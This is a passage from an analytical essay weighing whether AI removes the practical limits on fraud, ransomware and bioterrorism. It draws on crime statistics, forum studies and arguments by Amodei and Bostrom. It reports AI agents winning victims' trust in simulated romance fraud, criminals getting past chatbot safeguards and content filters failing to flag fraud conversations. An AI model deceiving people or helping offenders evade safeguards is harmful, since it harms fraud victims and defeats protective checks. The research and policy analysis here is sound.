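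*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, is more hopeful. It argues that with enough coordination AI could let defenders detect attacks, repair systems and recover at machine speed. Recent repairs by software makers offer some support for this. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux project had repaired more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

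A repair protects only the organisations that install it. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC urged organisations to expose less to the internet and to apply fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Many organisations have neglected much simpler precautions for years, so faster repairs will probably help mainly the companies that were already careful.

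Speed matters less in crimes that depend on trust. A romance fraudster who asked for money on the first evening would frighten off most victims, so an AI system gains little by typing faster. But it can keep up the conversation for as long as it takes to build trust.

### Crime that runs unattended

AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* lists three capabilities that concern the institute. AI can generate realistic audio, video and images for deception. It can plan and adapt a complex attack. Agents that act on their own may also allow "persistent large-scale criminal activity" without human oversight. The list is meant to guide AISI's research, which looks for the stages of a crime where AI could help most and measures uplift, which is how much more an offender achieves with AI than without it.

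An AI agent that ran unattended would let an offender commit crimes without giving up wages. In the earlier worked example, a person who gave up $2,000 in wages for a month of fraud ended up $200 worse off. If an agent did all the work at no extra cost, the person could keep the job and end up $1,800 better off. The change would be largest for people with well-paid jobs, who now give up the most wages when they spend time on crime. They would still risk their careers if caught, and many would refuse on moral grounds.

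The length of time an agent can work alone is increasing fast. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, almost a sixfold increase each year. Two models tested later did substantially better than the trend.

AI agents may be able to sustain a conversation more easily than an intrusion. Gressel and colleagues had 22 people exchange messages for a week with a human operator and an AI agent, and told them that both were human. The participants trusted the agent more and went along with 46 per cent of its requests, compared with 18 per cent of the human's. The sample was small, and a week is short for a fraud that can last months, but the trial tested the work that occupies most of the staff in romance-baiting operations.

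An unsupervised agent will also make mistakes. Carlini and colleagues think this hardly matters to criminals, because if 10 per cent of attempts fail when the model reports a weakness that doesn't exist, the offender loses 10 per cent of the value. That is true only if failure has no further consequences, but a failed attempt can alert a bank, use up a mule account or leave evidence.

Suppose each attempt carries an independent one in a thousand chance of exposing the person behind it. Someone who makes ten attempts then has about a 1 per cent chance of being exposed, while someone whose agent makes a thousand has about a 63 per cent chance. An offender who uses agents to make more attempts therefore runs a greater overall risk of arrest, provided the police have time to follow up the evidence.

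## The case that the limits fail only for rare and very severe crimes

A fraudster who makes thousands of attempts gives banks and police many chances to notice, while someone who plans a single devastating attack gives them very few. People who hold the middle view think institutions can absorb more fraud and extortion, at a price, because banks, companies and courts adjust as losses grow. They doubt that this would work for an attack that could kill millions of people the first time it succeeded.

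### Crimes that repeat and crimes that happen once

Suppose a country has a million frauds a year, each costing the victim $1,000, and AI raises the number by a tenth. Victims lose another $100 million, but banks also see 100,000 more cases, which is plenty to work out what has changed and which payments to block.

Suppose a catastrophic attack happens once in 20 years on average, and AI doubles the rate to once in 10. The chance of five years without an attack is 78 per cent at the old rate and 61 per cent at the new one. After five years without an attack, an analyst who first thought the two rates equally likely would put the probability of the old rate at only 56 per cent. The analyst would learn more from an attack, but only after people had been harmed.

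Deterrence is also weaker, since prison means little to an attacker who expects to die. The police can still stop such a person, but they have to make the arrest before the attack.

But some mass attackers do fear the police. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, after years of failed work on biological weapons. In 1990 the police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police did not know about. It did not resume the biological work until 1992, so arrests for an ordinary crime delayed that work by about two years.

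### Two groups that barely overlap

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a detailed version of the argument in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (26 January 2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

Amodei starts from the premise that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability. Few people have either, and very few have both, because someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and so has a great deal to lose. A disturbed loner may have the motive but lacks the skill. A sufficiently capable AI system could make up for that by guiding the loner through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer fix a computer. People could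 then have the ability without the training and self-discipline that tend to keep them away from mass murder.

Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible. He worries about the risk across millions of people over several years, because even a very rare motive "only has to materialize once".

The arithmetic is simple. Let M be the number of people with the motive and a the share of them who are capable. The dangerous group has M × a members. If each of them has a chance q of carrying out an attack in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one attack in t years is

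1 − (1 − q)^(M × a × t).

In the invented example below, 10,000 people have the motive, and each one who is also capable has a 1 in 2,000 chance of attacking in a given year.

| Share who are capable | People with motive and ability | Chance of an attack within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 5% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 20 | 10% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 30 | 14% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 39% |

People are no more malicious in the last row than in the first. The result depends heavily on how much AI changes the capable share, and on the assumption that newly capable people are as likely to act as those who were already capable.

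The idea is older than the essay. *Dark Speculation* (2025) credits the writer Holden Karnofsky with a 2022 version in which AI gives people who want a biological weapon the skills to make one. Amodei traces the worry to the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals" about 25 years ago.

Amodei only partly fits the middle view, since he also predicts in the essay that AI-led cyberattacks will become a serious and unprecedented threat. He concentrates on biology because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them.

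### The vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the most general form of the argument. It calls a world vulnerable, roughly, if some level of technological development would almost certainly devastate civilisation by default. "By default" means under conditions much like today's, where governments have limited ability to stop people before they act or to cooperate with one another, and where human motives vary so widely that a small number of people would choose destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

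In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom imagines that physics had allowed anyone to build a nuclear weapon from common materials. Even with people no worse than they are, someone would eventually have destroyed a city, and others would have followed. Bostrom also considers dangers that don't require malice, such as weapons that give an advantage to whichever country strikes first.

Bostrom does not claim that such a technology exists or that the present world is vulnerable. Amodei, in effect, proposes a candidate. Unlike easy nukes, this weapon would remain hard to make, but AI would make more people capable of making it. The danger would be much smaller if there were even one essential step that AI could not help with and the attacker could not get past in another way.

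The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking. He also worried that very unlikely but extreme scenarios are a poor basis for policy, comparing this to lawyers' long-held belief that "bad cases make bad law".

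The lack of an upward trend is good evidence against a steady rise in danger, but weaker evidence against a sudden one, because easy nukes would have produced no such trend before the first explosion. But Hanson's complaint also applies to the numbers in the table. Nobody knows how many people have the motive, so the argument can show how a risk would grow but not that it is large.

### Why attackers have failed

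About one in 5,000 recorded terrorist attacks is biological, according to an estimate cited in *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*. Terrorist groups strongly prefer conventional weapons, which usually cause more casualties.

Aum Shinrikyo is the main exception, and it had advantages that few groups could match. Bleek reports that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. But its biological attacks apparently harmed no one, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves to the agents.

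Bleek concludes that Aum Shinrikyo probably never obtained a dangerous biological agent, and that if it had, it would probably have failed to produce or disperse it. The cult struggled partly because the work was difficult and partly because it bungled the work, had a short attention span and neglected technical problems. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, inferred that mass-casualty bioterrorism is considerably harder than many had alleged.

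Much of the difficulty lay in tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing something rather than reading about it. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes a disagreement over how much this explains. Researchers who studied Aum thought biological weapons require more tacit knowledge than chemical ones, which would help explain why the cult's nerve gas killed people and its biological agents did not. Others hold that every kind of scientific work requires it. The sociologist Harry Collins has found that even using a bread machine, which comes with instructions, involves tacit knowledge.

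An attack is much easier for someone who already has the knowledge and the materials. The only successful attack with a highly dangerous pathogen between 1975 and 2016 used anthrax letters, sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* attributes the attack to a US bioweapons researcher who stole a sample from the laboratory where he worked. The letters killed five people, far fewer than the millions in Amodei's scenario, but one person with both motive and ability had carried out a pathogen attack, which a wealthy cult had failed to do.

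Sceptics also question whether attackers want to kill on a huge scale. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* argues that the three confirmed biological attacks on people were meant to cause panic and disruption rather than heavy loss of life. This fits the followers of the guru Rajneesh, who in 1984 made 751 people in Oregon ill, none fatally, to keep voters from the polls. But Bleek's account of Aum is different, because the cult's leader came to believe that it should hasten the apocalypse. A wish to kill on a huge scale is rare, but at least one well-funded group has had it.

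### Whether ability and motive pull apart

Amodei says that ability is rare, and also suggests that capable people are less likely to have the motive. The argument can hold without this second claim. Suppose one adult in a thousand has the necessary skill. If skill and motive are unrelated, about ten of the 10,000 motivated people have it today. If skilled people are less drawn to mass murder, fewer than ten do, and AI that raised the share of motivated people with the skill to one in a hundred would make a larger proportional difference. If skilled people are more drawn to it, AI would make a smaller difference.

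There is little evidence on which of these is true. Amodei acknowledges that many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to count against a negative relationship between ability and motive. He replies that only able people succeed at hard attacks, so the successful attackers will be able even if most people with the motive are not. This reasoning is sound for hard attacks, but it is less convincing for the many terrorist attacks that need little technical skill, because less able people can succeed at those too. A degree is also a crude measure of ability, since very few educated people can do this kind of laboratory work.

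Aum brought motive and ability together in another way. The essay wrongly names Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology, as the cult's leader. The leader was Shoko Asahara, who had practised acupuncture and massage. Asahara supplied the motive and recruited followers with scientific training. An organisation can therefore combine motive and ability without AI, but it has to find skilled people willing to take part, so AI would matter most to a person who cannot recruit anyone.

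### Whether AI helps with the steps that failed

Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI models might already double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. In the invented example, this would raise the chance of an attack within ten years from 5 per cent to between 10 and 14 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for a tenfold increase. By January 2026, Amodei thought that models without safeguards were approaching the point where they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but no specific training in biology, through the whole process.

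A randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site had less alarming results. It gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete a series of tasks in viral genetics. Some could use leading models from 2025 with safeguards switched off, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the series, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group. If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages represent four and five people.

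The trial is strong evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. But it had so few successes that it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It is also weak evidence about the more capable models of late 2026. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) found a worrying lack of studies like this one, which measure how much a malicious user gains from a model beyond what documents, search engines and ordinary software already provide.

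The researcher Antonia Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. She found that both major factions used AI for weapons, tactics and security, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. One former fighter told her, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," the Washington Examiner reported in *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

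Accurate AI advice did not always work in practice. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes how one faction used AI to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight managed it. The fighters still had to practise, but the group was willing to accept losses until some of them had learned. Juelich found that the group's use of AI remained conventional, although some former members said it had previously considered mass-casualty weapons.

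Attackers also need materials, which AI advice cannot supply. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) found little evidence that AI had substantially improved the outcomes of attacks and plots in 2025. In the near term, it considers more attempts a realistic possibility but more severe attacks unlikely, because attackers still have to acquire materials, build physical capabilities and avoid detection. It expects that AI agents will later make an increase in attempts likely.

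How hard it is to get the necessary materials depends partly on the companies that sell them. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers of made-to-order genetic material filled a test order that proper screening should have caught. Mandatory screening would make the materials harder to get however AI develops, and Amodei supports it in addition to safeguards on models.

### Whether anyone would see it through

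Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who could use AI to carry out a biological attack may not do so. Such an attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. It might also take months of careful work and more patience than most disturbed loners have.

The objection is that the lack of discipline that kept the newcomers from acquiring the skill would also keep most of them from using it. This changes the arithmetic considerably. If half of the ten people capable today would persist to the end, but only one in thirty of the 90 whom AI makes capable would do so, the number of serious attackers rises from five to eight. It would rise to fifty if the newcomers were as persistent as the original ten.

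Violent extremists also tend to favour simpler weapons. Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, draw on the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that such extremists adopt technologies that are cheap, easy to use and available off the shelf. A chatbot fits that description, but a long laboratory project has none of these qualities.

Amodei replies that impatience is "very flimsy protection". Ideological terrorists can be patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were, and the kinds of murder people commit change over time. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shooting became more common later, apparently because killers copied one another rather than because of new technology. The reply is persuasive about organised groups, since Aum kept trying for years after repeated failures. For loners, it shows only that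 their habits could change, and they would need less patience if an AI agent took over more of the work.

### Warnings before an attack

Long preparation leaves evidence for the authorities to find, so they may be able to learn from more than completed attacks. Aum's violence escalated over several years, from concealing an accidental death to murdering individuals and then attacking crowds. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings. The police visited and took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Bleek concludes that failed attacks can be a sign of more effective ones to come, and that a firm response to early offences may prevent later ones.

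Plots that involve AI are now common enough to study. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America that have involved generative AI since the start of 2025. Investigators can learn from these plots how attackers approach chatbots and where they get stuck. They can learn much less about an attacker who works alone with an open-weight model and has made no earlier attempts.

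The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur, though nobody will be able to score them fully until it happens.

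## Whether crime figures show a break with the past

Fraud and extortion are common enough for police to count them every year. If AI had already removed the limits on these crimes, the totals should be growing faster than they used to. In the United States, victims of online crime reported losses of $20.877 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, 26 per cent more than in 2024, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

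### Losses and complaints

| Year | Reported losses | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022. Losses grew by about 57 per cent a year in the two years to 2022 and by about 27 per cent a year in the next three. The pandemic probably inflated the earlier rate by moving much of daily life online, but losses had roughly quadrupled between 2015 and 2020, growing by about 32 per cent a year. Growth in 2025 was not unusual compared with either earlier period.

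Annual growth has ranged from 21 to 64 per cent, so AI could have added ten percentage points in 2025 without pushing growth outside that range. The 2025 figure is therefore only weak evidence against an AI effect.

The number of complaints looks more like a break. It rose by 9 per cent over the four years to 2024, then by 17 per cent in 2025, from 859,532 to 1,008,597, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The average loss per complaint rose from about $5,300 in 2020 to $19,300 in 2024 and $20,700 in 2025. Total losses therefore grew mainly because the average loss rose until 2024, and mainly because more people complained in 2025. An AI system that let offenders approach more people would increase the number of complaints, but so would a rise in the share of victims who know where to complain.

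### What victims notice

In the 2025 edition, the FBI reported AI-related losses separately for the first time, as PPC Land noted. The centre received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, about 2 per cent of all complaints. The people who made them had lost $893 million, about 4 per cent of all reported losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of this, about 7 per cent of the $8.648 billion lost to all investment fraud.

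These figures almost certainly miss a lot of AI use, because victims can only mention AI if they notice it. People may spot a face that moves oddly on a video call, but they cannot tell from a well-written message whether a person or a model wrote it. The FBI concludes that many victims of investment fraud do not realise how far AI may be involved, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks the count could be too low. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78 per cent of them did not even know they were being defrauded.

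The count could also include frauds in which the offender made no use of AI. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) describes scams that sold investments in fake AI trading platforms. Those fraudsters also made deepfake videos, but anyone can advertise an AI product without using AI, and a victim might well mention AI in a complaint.

If AI were causing the growth in complaints, the types of crime in which victims most often mention AI should be growing fastest. The FBI's figures allow a rough check of this.

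| Type of crime | Growth in complaints, 2023 to 2024 | Growth in complaints, 2024 to 2025 | Share of 2025 complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 21% | 52% | 6.0% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | Under 1% | 29% | 2.7% |
| Extortion | 79% | 3% | 2.0% |
| Technical support fraud | −4% | 33% | 1.2% |
| Government impersonation | 22% | 87% | 0.8% |
| Phishing and spoofing | −35% | −1% | 0.4% |

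Investment fraud fits the prediction because it grew rapidly and had the most mentions of AI. Complaints about government impersonation nearly doubled, but fewer than one in a hundred mentioned AI, which does not fit. Phishing complaints fell slightly, even though experiments have found that AI writes effective phishing messages. But people do not report messages they never recognised as phishing. The table is therefore equally consistent with AI having driven most of the growth without victims being able to tell, and with something else having driven it.

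Complaints that mention AI account for little of the rise in reported losses. Without them, losses would still have risen by about 20 per cent.

### A survey answer that became a crime rate

In August 2026 INTERPOL (2026), the international police organisation, announced that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes" in Africa. The figure comes from a questionnaire sent to 49 African countries, 36 of which replied. It asked how often AI was used in cybercrime cases and offered the answers "frequently", "occasionally", "rarely", "never" and "not sure". INTERPOL added the 8 per cent of respondents who answered "frequently" to the 47 per cent who answered "occasionally".

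Those percentages match 3 and 17 of the 36 countries, so the 55 per cent is very probably a share of countries, not of crimes. Police in a country where AI turned up in one case in fifty could reasonably have answered "occasionally". But INTERPOL described the result as a share of cases, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol* then gave it as 55 per cent of "all reported digital crime".

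Many of the police forces were also poorly placed to judge whether AI was involved. According to the same survey, only 22 per cent of digital forensic units had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats, and INTERPOL adds that most frontline officers had no training in recognising AI-generated material. They could easily have missed AI in some cases and wrongly suspected it in others. INTERPOL does not sell security products, but companies that do, including Fortinet and TrendAI, supplied data for other parts of the assessment.

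INTERPOL also reports that losses from cybercrime in Africa rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and the number of identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. It attributes the rise in victims mainly to AI-facilitated scams, credential theft and automated manipulation. But it also describes one network based in Zambia that took $300 million from 60,000 people. If the 2025 totals include that network, it could account for both increases.

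### Sixteen complaints or 84 per cent of victims

The highest figure appeared in October 2026, in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. It comes from Semperis, a company that sells protection and recovery for the software that controls who can log in to a network. Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that every respondent worked for an organisation that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack.

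Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* defines AI involvement very broadly, as attacks that "weaponized AI in some way". Forty per cent of respondents said they had suffered an AI-based attack, and 44 per cent said attackers had exploited the respondents' own AI agents or systems. The two figures add up to exactly 84, which suggests that Semperis combined them. If so, the AI belonged to the victim in more than half of the cases. That would support the University of Edinburgh's warning about poorly secured AI systems more than the idea that criminals have become more capable.

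Semperis presents the 84 per cent as the share of attacks that involved AI, while CBS News presents it as the share of victims that faced such an attack. The difference matters because 69 per cent of the organisations had been attacked more than once within a year. If every organisation had been attacked three times, and 84 per cent of them had seen AI used in just one of those attacks, AI would have played a part in only 28 per cent of attacks.

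Semperis also found that 87 per cent of attacks compromised identity systems and that only half of victims had dedicated backups for them. Semperis sells such backups, so it benefits from both findings. This gives the company a reason to prefer a broad definition and a large headline number, but does not make the answers false.

Other security companies got different results when they asked different questions. Proofpoint (2026), which sells protection against attacks on an organisation's staff, surveyed 953 security professionals in 12 countries. Of the organisations affected by ransomware, 65 per cent said that AI had made the attack more effective. But victims cannot compare the attack with the same attack carried out without AI. In *AI Enhanced Two Thirds of Ransomware Attacks*, Greenberg reports a more measured view from Proofpoint's chief strategy officer, Ryan Kalember, who said that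 AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware" but had improved the attacks that lead to it.

IBM, which sells security services, sponsors a yearly study of data breaches by the Ponemon Institute. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled*. Just over a quarter of organisations worldwide, and 22 per cent in the United Kingdom, reported AI-generated attacks. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* adds that AI-driven attacks rose by 56 per cent in a year, while the average cost of a British breach fell to £3.13 million. A yearly study can show a trend, but victims may also have become more willing to blame AI.

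| Source | What the figure counts | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Ransomware complaints that mention AI | 0.4% |
| FBI | Losses from all internet crime, in complaints that mention AI | 4% |
| IBM | Breached organisations that reported an AI-generated attack | Just over 25% |
| INTERPOL | African countries whose police saw AI in cases at least occasionally | 55% |
| Proofpoint | Ransomware victims who thought AI made the attack more effective | 65% |
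| Semperis | Ransomware victims who reported AI in any role, including as a target | 84% |

One might expect the gap between 4 and 84 per cent to shrink once both figures cover the same crime. It grows instead. Of the 3,611 ransomware complaints that the FBI received in 2025, 16 mentioned AI, and they recorded no losses at all. (The FBI warns that its ransomware losses are artificially low, because they normally leave out lost business and repairs, and some victims give no figure.)

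Most of the gap probably comes from how each organisation collected its data. The FBI counts complaints that happen to contain information about AI, from people who mainly want to report a crime. Semperis asked security professionals directly about AI and counted almost any connection to it. Neither organisation required an investigator to examine the attack and establish whether the offender had used AI. The true share of ransomware attacks in which offenders used AI could lie almost anywhere between the two figures.

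Even the growth of ransomware as a whole is uncertain. The security company Malwarebytes found that attacks rose by 8 per cent in 2025 and that people at keyboards still carried out most intrusions, according to TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025* (2026). Complaints to the FBI rose by 14 per cent. Digital IT News' *KELA Report Shows Surge in Cybercrime Driven by AI Threats* reports a 45 per cent increase in recorded victims, to 7,549.

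*The State of Ransomware 2026*, a survey by the security company Sophos, found that the median ransom demand and the median payment both fell. That could mean gangs have begun to attack smaller victims, as predicted by those who expect AI to make attacks cheaper. It could also mean that victims have become less willing to pay. In the Semperis surveys, the share of organisations that paid fell from 78 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2026.

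### Using AI and needing it

Even if investigators established that offenders had used AI in 84 per cent of attacks, they would not know how many attacks AI had caused, because many of those offenders would have attacked anyway.

Let u be the share of crimes in which offenders use AI, and let k be the uplift, expressed as the number of crimes those offenders commit with AI for every one they would have committed without it. The share of all crime that would not have happened without AI is then

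u(1 − 1/k).

| Share of crimes that use AI (u) | Uplift (k) | Share of crime that AI caused |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 1.05 | 4% |
| 84% | 2 | 42% |
| 4% | 2 | 2% |

If AI makes offenders only 5 per cent more productive, crime would hardly change even if nearly all of them used it. The formula does not account for the possibility that AI might increase the amount stolen in each crime rather than the number of crimes, or that offenders who use AI might take victims from those who do not. Every figure from the FBI, INTERPOL and the security companies is at best an estimate of u, the share of offenders who use AI, but the disagreement over whether the old limits hold is mostly about k, how much more productive AI makes them.

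### Separating AI from ordinary growth

The FBI's next annual report will allow the first year-on-year comparison of complaints that mention AI. It will also cover the rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC saw from September 2026, which came too late for the 2025 figures. But if mentions double, it will be hard to tell whether offenders used AI more or victims became more alert to it.

Investigators could better estimate u by randomly sampling complaints each year and checking the messages, malicious software and any devices police had seized for traces of AI. A few thousand complaints would be enough to show a large change, provided investigators used the same definition every year and recorded the cases where they could not tell.

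AI companies have another kind of evidence, because they can see what offenders ask their models to do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques to classify attacks that Anthropic had investigated over the previous year, and Verizon included some of the results in its annual report on data breaches. Such records do not depend on victims noticing an attack, but they miss offenders whom the company fails to detect and those who use open-weight models.

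Measuring k requires a comparison with what offenders would have done without AI. Researchers could make one such comparison when an AI company bans a criminal group that police or security researchers are already tracking. If the group's attacks fell by half while those of similar groups stayed level, its uplift would have been about two. If its attacks didn't change, either the AI had added little or the group had switched to another model, and the researchers would need to find out which.

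Another test is to compare fraud losses between countries with different languages. Few foreign offenders could once write convincing Icelandic, for example, so a model that writes it well should make more difference in Iceland than in countries whose language offenders already knew. If AI has a large effect, fraud losses in Iceland should have risen further above their earlier trend than losses in English-speaking countries did, and the difference should have appeared only after models could write good Icelandic.

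## Whether skill and labour were what held criminals back

Offenders' own conversations, and experiments that hand part of the work to a machine, give some idea of how much more an offender achieves with AI, which crime totals cannot show. This evidence suggests that a lack of technical skill held back few online criminals, and that a shortage of labour held back more, especially in frauds that depend on long conversations with victims.

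Most of the evidence from offenders comes from three studies of online forums.

| Study | Where | Period | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Open cybercrime forums | November 2022 to July 2026 | 97,895 threads up to December 2025, of which they read 3,203; 175,290 threads once extended to July 2026, of which they read 575 |
| Dupont and colleagues | 21 forums, some open only to vetted members | January to July 2025 | 163 conversations with 2,264 messages |
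| Sundriyal and colleagues | Nine fraud communities on Dread | February 2018 to January 2026 | 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, searched for AI terms |

Hughes and colleagues began with an archive of more than 100 million posts and kept the threads that contained AI-related words. Of the threads they read, they chose 600 at random, half of them spread across topics. A language model selected the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about coding or hacking with AI. On their own, the model's selections would have made AI coding look far more common than it was. But they are useful for judging whether AI supplies missing skill, because if beginners were learning to hack from chatbots, they would probably have mentioned it in those threads.

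### Beginners and "dark AI"

Since 2023, sellers have offered beginners "dark AI" chatbots, supposedly stripped of their safeguards and trained for crime. Forum members asked for free access and speculated about the future of hacking. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used these products successfully to learn to hack or to write working tools. The apparent developers of one much-publicised product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

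In a paper that Schneier (2026) shared in *How Hackers Are Thinking About AI*, Dupont and colleagues counted 27 criminal AI products in 50 conversations. All but six came up only once or twice, and experienced members dismissed several as scams or marketing stunts. At least some of the doubters could use the tools. The researchers rated about a third of the conversations as highly expert.

Free tutoring from AI made so little difference partly because beginners could already rent services or copy ready-made scripts, and because AI-written programs often didn't work. When one member explained how to disguise malware with a chatbot's help, another replied that a security analyst facing such work could finish the day's job in an hour.

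Beginners were still complaining in the first half of 2026 that they could not get anything useful out of AI. But the data end in July, before the tests in which GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network. The evidence that beginners gain little is therefore stronger for the chatbots of 2023 to 2025 than for agents that can find and fix their own mistakes.

### What skilled programmers gained

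People who could already program found AI more useful than others did, often in their day jobs or hobbies. One member had tried ten scripts for sorting email before ChatGPT produced one that worked first time. In criminal projects, programmers mostly used AI to check errors and fill in routine code, as they had used search engines and cheat sheets. Some worried that their skills were fading. Hughes and colleagues warn that people are poor judges of their own productivity, and that those who gain most may have the least reason to post about it.

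The evidence that AI coding spread from January 2026 is weaker. The language model picked 548 of the 575 threads that Hughes and colleagues read, so their sample probably exaggerates how much members discussed coding. However, mentions of Claude also rose rapidly in their keyword counts, which this selection does not affect.

Faster programming did not make the programmers rich. Many reported that software prices were falling and freelance work was becoming scarce. Others announced that they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. In one typical thread about personal finances, members mentioned doing low-paid manual work to supplement their income from fraud. Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI coding had become a new baseline rather than a source of extra profit.

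This is what one would expect in a competitive market. If every seller can write software faster, buyers get most of the benefit through lower prices. Many of the buyers here are other criminals, so AI could make fraud cheaper even if the programmers earn no more. In the earlier worked example, the fraudster spent $400 on tools and ended the month $200 worse off than in a lawful job. If the tools were half the price, the fraudster would earn the same from either.

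### How much safeguards slowed them down

Forum members had some early success bypassing the safeguards on mainstream chatbots. From late 2024 they found this much harder, and working methods usually failed within a week. Many turned to open-weight models, which were slower and less capable and needed expensive hardware.

Hughes and colleagues, who are generally critical of the AI industry, call this compelling evidence that safeguards work. A determined person can still get past them, but it is difficult to build a business on a tool that may fail in a few days. They suggest tracking what sellers charge for abusive images that mainstream models refuse to make. A rise in the price would be a sign that the safeguards had become harder to evade.

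Fear of being watched also discouraged some offenders. Members in Dupont and colleagues' sample believed that OpenAI and Anthropic were cooperating with the police. They were also wary of criminal alternatives, since the seller of a dark AI product might be running a police trap or taking what customers had stolen.

Safeguards seem much less effective against fraud that consists of friendly conversation. Gressel and colleagues tested content filters from Google, Meta and OpenAI on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, each lasting a week. The filters flagged a few, but always for the wrong reason, such as classifying an innocent joke as harassment. Befriending someone is not harmful in itself, and the conversations stopped before anyone asked for money. The test covered filters that AI companies offer to developers, so it does not show whether the companies' own investigators could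 spot a fraud operation from its accounts.

The forum evidence on safeguards also depends on open-weight models being noticeably worse than closed ones. That was true for most of the period, but the gap in hacking ability had narrowed by August 2026.

### Cheap labour and crowded markets

AI was most useful in schemes that earn so little per attempt that they are profitable only when automated. Forum members used it to fill websites with articles that attract advertising money, write e-books, run fake social media accounts and hold romantic conversations. According to the University of Edinburgh, offenders had the most success hiding the patterns that defenders look for and running social media bots for fraud and misogynistic harassment.

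Labour did limit these schemes, but once AI supplied more labour, other limits quickly appeared. Many of the methods members shared brought in only a few hundred dollars a week and still needed a lot of human editing. People who ran advertising websites complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors. They responded by publishing more pages, each of which earned less.

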